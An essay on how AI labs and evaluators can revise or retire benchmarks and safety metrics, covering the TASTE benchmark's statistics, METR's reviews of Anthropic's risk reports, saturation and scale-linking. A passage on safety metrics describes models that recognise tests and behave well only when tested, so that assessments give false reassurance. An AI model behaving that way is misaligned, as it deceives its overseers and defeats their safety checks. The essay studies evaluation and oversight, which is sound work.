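Cognition could replace FrontierCode 1.1 without asking anyone because it owned the test. Most AI labs and evaluators have less freedom because other people already use their metrics to judge papers, choose which software to buy, or decide what safeguards a model needs. When a metric changes, someone can lose a publication or a contract, even if the new metric is better.

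### What depends on the scores

Metrics affect individual researchers most clearly through publication. Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed language-processing researchers, who said that reviewers expect a comparison with the top models, and employers count papers at leading conferences when they hire.

Scores also help sell models. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) writes that they regularly appear in launch posts and sales presentations. He cites a survey of 100 chief information officers, which found that companies routinely consider external benchmark scores when choosing a model.

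Some test scores inform safety decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its tests of dangerous abilities by the threshold they help to assess, such as "High" biological capability, and lists others separately as informational. A forum post by ptd (2026), *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform*, quotes OpenAI's announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra is its first released model to reach the High level for speeding up AI research. OpenAI defines that level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers an extra, highly capable research engineer, compared with 2024. A test score can only be indirect evidence that a model speeds up research that much.

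There is little evidence that scores affect pay and promotion inside AI labs. US mutual funds must disclose how they pay their managers, but no similar rule makes AI labs disclose how they set researchers' bonuses. Labs plausibly reward teams that raise a headline score, since the score helps sell the model. This is a guess based on incentives, not on contracts or promotion records like the ones researchers have for fund managers and professors. Anyone revising a metric inside a lab should therefore first find out which bonuses, job offers and promotions use it.

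### A safety benchmark with too few questions

TASTE is a benchmark that tests whether AI models can tell good safety research proposals from weaker ones. Labs may one day want models to do much of their safety research, and a model that picks poor projects would waste the effort. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built the benchmark at Anthropic in three stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions.
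2. Ten safety researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers for each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
3. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals for which one researcher felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer.

This left 92 pairs. Other researchers agreed with the official answers an estimated 77% of the time. Of 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the weakest scored about 41%.

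A model that guesses will average 50%, with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92), or 5.2 percentage points. Fable 5's score is 1.9 standard errors above chance, just short of the usual cut-off, which is 60.2% here. Baig and colleagues call the score "narrowly above chance", which could be right if the unrounded figure is slightly higher.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If 19 models all guessed independently, the best would score about 59.6% on average and the worst about 40.4%, which is almost exactly the range that Baig and colleagues observed. The 92 pairs also draw on only 50 proposals, some of which appear in as many as ten pairs, so a model that misjudges one of those proposals could lose up to 11 points. The true margin of error is therefore probably wider than the simple formula gives.

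Fable 5 may still have some skill. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same runs as the overall score, its accuracy on the other 18 pairs was about 23%.

| Pairs | Number | Fable 5's accuracy | Standard errors from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 60% | 1.9 above |
| Proposals answering different questions | 74 | 69% | 3.3 above |
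| Proposals answering the same question | 18 | about 23% | 2.3 below |

The last row looks like systematic error. Baig and colleagues told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on these 18 pairs. Splitting a small sample after seeing the results can produce false patterns, so this pattern would need confirmation on new pairs.

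A lab can conclude from TASTE that Fable 5 agrees with experts less often than other experts do, because the 17-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors, even after allowing for uncertainty in the human figure. The lab should not use the results to rank the 19 models or pay a team for moving from 50% to 60%. A test would need about 194 independent pairs, roughly twice as many as TASTE has, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with 60% accuracy from one that guesses.

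The result is also a good enough reason not to let models choose safety projects unsupervised, because that decision needs only a lack of proof that they choose well. But a similar score on a test of a dangerous ability would be weak reassurance, since the test might have failed to bring out an ability the model has. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* makes the related objection that researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning. Both may have performed below their ability.

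### What is different about safety metrics

A lab that keeps a poor coding benchmark may give the wrong team a bonus, but keeping a poor safety metric may lead it to release a dangerous model that it believes is safe.

In October 2026, three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, examined Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

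A numerical example shows why this matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that an assessment finds "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk really is low. If it also finds "low risk" in 80% of the cases where the risk is high, a reassuring result lowers the chance of high risk only to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

If the assessment missed only 20% of high-risk cases, the same result would lower the chance to about 2.3%.

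Repeating the tests would not help much if they miss the same problems every time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes one way this could happen, in which models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would give the same false reassurance on every run.

Dropping a safety metric can also make a lab look as if it is weakening a commitment. Anthropic's report covers changes to its safety policy, including an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said it was plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This does not show that Anthropic revised the threshold to avoid crossing it, and a company may have good technical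 reasons for a revision. But when models are close to a threshold, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the metric or weakens the commitment.

Some safety metrics have to change anyway. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum. Once a test saturates, evaluators can no longer use it to rank the best models at a skill such as coding or to rule out a danger.

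The choice of replacement metric can determine what evaluators find. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) also measures research taste, but it has models design experiments on eight AI research problems, which a separate program carries out. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a margin of error from 1.15 to 4.37. By this measure, the best models' ability had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Measured by the quality of the final results from the same experiments, it had doubled every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. A lab that had promised extra precautions if progress sped up could therefore decide whether the promise applied by choosing which measure to use.

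### Publish reliability before attaching stakes

An evaluator should estimate a metric's reliability before anyone's pay or publication depends on it. At that point nobody has a high score to be proud of or a bonus to protect, so people have little reason to resist evidence that the metric rewards noise.

Ganhotra proposes a norm of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each published score would come with a record of

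- how people checked the benchmark and what they removed
- any requirements in the tests that the tasks do not mention
- what the developers did to keep answers out of training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score, if part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra would apply the same norm to companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but did not describe how it built or checked the test. Assuming the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.4 points if the test had 100 tasks, so the 4.6-point gain could easily be luck. With 1,000 tasks, the standard error would be about 2.0 points and the gain would probably be real.

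Disclosure alone may not change much. Ganhotra points out that in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both added footnotes to their coding scores about memorised answers but kept reporting the scores. Zimmermann found that unwelcome feedback fades from memory within a month, so it may help to print the uncertainty beside every score, where readers see it each time, as well as in the paper that introduced the benchmark.

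Checking a small benchmark takes a modest amount of work. For TASTE, four people each spent two and a half hours on each of nine groups of questions, for a total of 90 hours, or about an hour for each pair in the final benchmark. Checking a large coding benchmark takes far more work, and other developers may not get the full benefit. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and Pro, but Ganhotra notes that it published its overall findings without its verdict on each task, so other developers could not simply remove the faulty tasks.

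### Fix the conditions for retirement in advance

Sunk cost makes a metric hard to drop because someone has to admit that it was a mistake. If the organisation announces at the start when it will retire the metric, managers can later drop it without having to admit that. Committing in advance also prevents the organisation from keeping the metric until dropping it is convenient.

Suppose an evaluator checks 50 random tasks from a benchmark every three months and retires the benchmark if more than five are broken. If 20% of all tasks are broken, one check has about a 95% chance of triggering retirement. If only 5% are broken, the chance is about 4%, but over four checks a year the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. The evaluator can reduce this by checking another 50 tasks before it acts. It could also sensibly retire a benchmark when models can recite the answers or when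 the top scores lie within each other's margins of error.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more gradual version. In its design for a benchmark called PeerBench, the organisers replace a fixed share of the questions every round. They may publish the old questions for other researchers to inspect, but never use published questions for scoring again. Leaked answers become useless once their questions are replaced, and nobody has to declare that the benchmark has failed.

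The evidence for this step is mostly indirect and comes from Britain, where yearly contract talks made it easier to cut the payment indicators for general practices. The main drawback is that a mechanical rule will sometimes retire a useful metric, and replacing that metric takes time and money.

### Let people outside the ranking decide

Neither the people a metric scores nor the people who chose it should decide whether to keep it. In Schultze and colleagues' experiments, students who had made the original choice judged unwelcome evidence more harshly.

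METR's reviews suggest that an outside reviewer can reach a less reassuring conclusion than the lab does. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR later concluded that newer models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, which was also a less reassuring view than Anthropic's.

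Outside evaluators depend on what the lab lets them see and publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. For its November work, METR saw much more private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered, but readers cannot check how well the evidence supported those conclusions.

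This step requires a lab to share some confidential information and takes everyone some time. An evaluator who needs the same lab's cooperation next year also has a reason to be lenient. If a metric affects only internal bonuses, the lab can save time and disclose less by letting a manager from an unrelated team decide.

### Audit the successor before recommending it

Users who want their results to stay comparable may all adopt a new metric before anyone has checked it, as many did when OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. Auditing a metric before recommending it guards against this.

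Good replacement metrics are scarce. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." Hill-climbing here means raising a score step by step. Raising scores is expensive, but he thinks developers have a much clearer method for doing it than for building meaningful tests of the best models.

A new benchmark can be unfair even if every answer in it is correct. Wohnig and colleagues criticise Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because its organisers kept only questions that five models had all failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any model not used in the selection. In an extreme case, two models might each solve a different half of all possible tasks. A test of only the tasks that the first solves and the second fails would score them 100% and 0%.

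Auditors should also compare the metric with the work it stands for. Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into an index of model capabilities, gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee. The index may still rank the models correctly, but a high rank does not show that a model can do a particular job.

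The faulty metric stays in use during the audit. An organisation can limit the damage by reducing the metric's weight as soon as it finds the fault, without waiting for a replacement.

### Run both metrics and link their scales

Users may hold on to an old metric because a new one would make past results useless for comparison. An evaluator can save much of that record by testing the same models on both. The simplest way to translate an old score is

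new equivalent = new mean + (new standard deviation / old standard deviation) × (old score − old mean)

Suppose a group of models averages 70% on the old test, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and 40% on the new one, with a standard deviation of 15. An old score of 80% is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to 40 + (15 / 10) × (80 − 70), or 55%, on the new test.

This works well only if the two tests measure nearly the same thing. If their correlation is only 0.6 and the scores follow a bell curve, models that scored 80% on the old test will average 49% on the new one, not the translated 55%. Their new scores will have a standard deviation of 12 points. Translated scores may then be good enough to track the progress of the whole field, but not to decide a bonus. New York City's summer-school mistake of 1999 shows the risk of attaching stakes to an unchecked translation.

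METR's time horizon makes revision easier because its unit has meaning outside the test. The horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person would take, at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. A two-hour horizon keeps its meaning when METR adds tasks, unlike a score of 60% on a particular set of questions. In version 1.1, released in January 2026, METR added more long tasks and re-estimated the horizons of earlier models, which gave users a consistent series. A model's estimate can still change with the tasks, so anyone who cites one should give the version.

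The new version, 1.1, soon reached its own limit. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a machine-generated summary of a METR assessment from that spring, reports that AI agents have a horizon of at least two days and that version 1.1 is saturated at that point. METR can tell when a horizon is longer than that but can't measure its length.

Linking the old and new tests requires running many models on both, which can be expensive for agents that work for hours on each task. It also requires access to old models, which developers sometimes withdraw, so an evaluator should run the new test on them while they are still available.

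### Protect people judged under the old metric

Staff who do well under the old formula may oppose a better one because they fear losing income. A lab can remove that fear by calculating bonuses under both formulas for a year and paying whichever is higher.

Suppose bonuses average $20,000 under either formula, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and each person's two results are unrelated because both are mostly luck. The higher of the two will average about $22,800, so guaranteeing people the higher bonus adds about 14% to that year's total. The guarantee costs less if the formulas tend to favour the same people. Paying the average of the two adds nothing to the total but leaves some people worse off.

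Britain did something similar when it cut performance indicators for doctors' practices and moved most of the money tied to them into the practices' basic funding. The doctors' union agreed to the change, though it might have agreed without the money. Guaranteed income also does little to persuade people who resist because the old score is part of how they see themselves.

The old metric will also have harmed some people, so a lab could let candidates reapply if it had rejected them mainly because of a score it no longer trusts. It could also count a good audit towards promotion. Wohnig and colleagues observe that machine learning researchers give work on datasets lower status than work on models, and one benchmark developer interviewed by Li and colleagues had stopped maintaining his benchmark because he saw no sign that anyone used it. For safety metrics, the most important protection is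 for employees whose tests reveal that a model is dangerous, because if a delayed launch lowers their bonus, they have a financial incentive to test less thoroughly.

### Announce the change with other users

If several users of a metric announce a change together, none of them faces the disadvantage of moving first. This directly addresses the coordination explanation. An experiment by Andreoni and colleagues supports the approach, since most groups in it dropped a harmful norm once their members had a common understanding of the benefits of doing so.

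Competing labs can cooperate on evaluation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. The labs would find it harder to agree on a benchmark that ranks them against one another, because each would know roughly which choice favoured its own models. They might agree more easily before any lab had seen its own score.

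Labs need time to negotiate a shared metric, and choosing a bad one together is worse than one lab doing so alone, because no group is left using a different metric to notice the problem. Smaller developers also need access to the new test, or they will keep using the old one whatever the large labs announce.

### Whether easier revision lets labs discard embarrassing metrics

Labs could use a procedure for replacing metrics to justify dropping the ones that make them look bad. They already change published results. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra and found that the model's hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, was changed from 4.2% to 2% on the afternoon of the launch. The rate for its predecessor was changed from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of the older model's to about a fifth.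 OpenAI explained that it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of performance. That may be true, but the changes came to light only because a journalist had archived copies to compare.

The company handled another revision better in the same month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, so readers can see what changed and when. In the September 9 entry, OpenAI reports that it clarified which of its alignment tests it built after training, and added a warning that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable.

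Noise makes it more tempting to switch metrics for convenience. If a lab tries five equally good metrics and keeps the one on which its model looks best, luck alone will raise the result by about 1.2 standard errors. Rules set in advance for retiring a metric make this harder because the lab can't choose when to switch. Reporting the old and new metrics together for a while also keeps the embarrassing score public. Banning revision would do less good, since a lab that scores well on a worthless test could keep using it.

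Safety metrics also need a rule for the period between one test and the next. Suppose a lab has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can automate AI research, and its test of that ability saturates. If retiring the test suspends the promise, the lab benefits from declaring the test saturated. A rule that treats the model as having crossed the threshold until a better test shows otherwise would instead give the lab a reason to build that test quickly. The drawback is that the lab pays for unnecessary safeguards if the model turns out to be harmless.

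A lab under commercial pressure could still rewrite such a rule, so the rule's strength depends on whether an outsider can object publicly when the lab breaks it. METR was poorly placed to do that in 2026, because Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review and redact its November ones.
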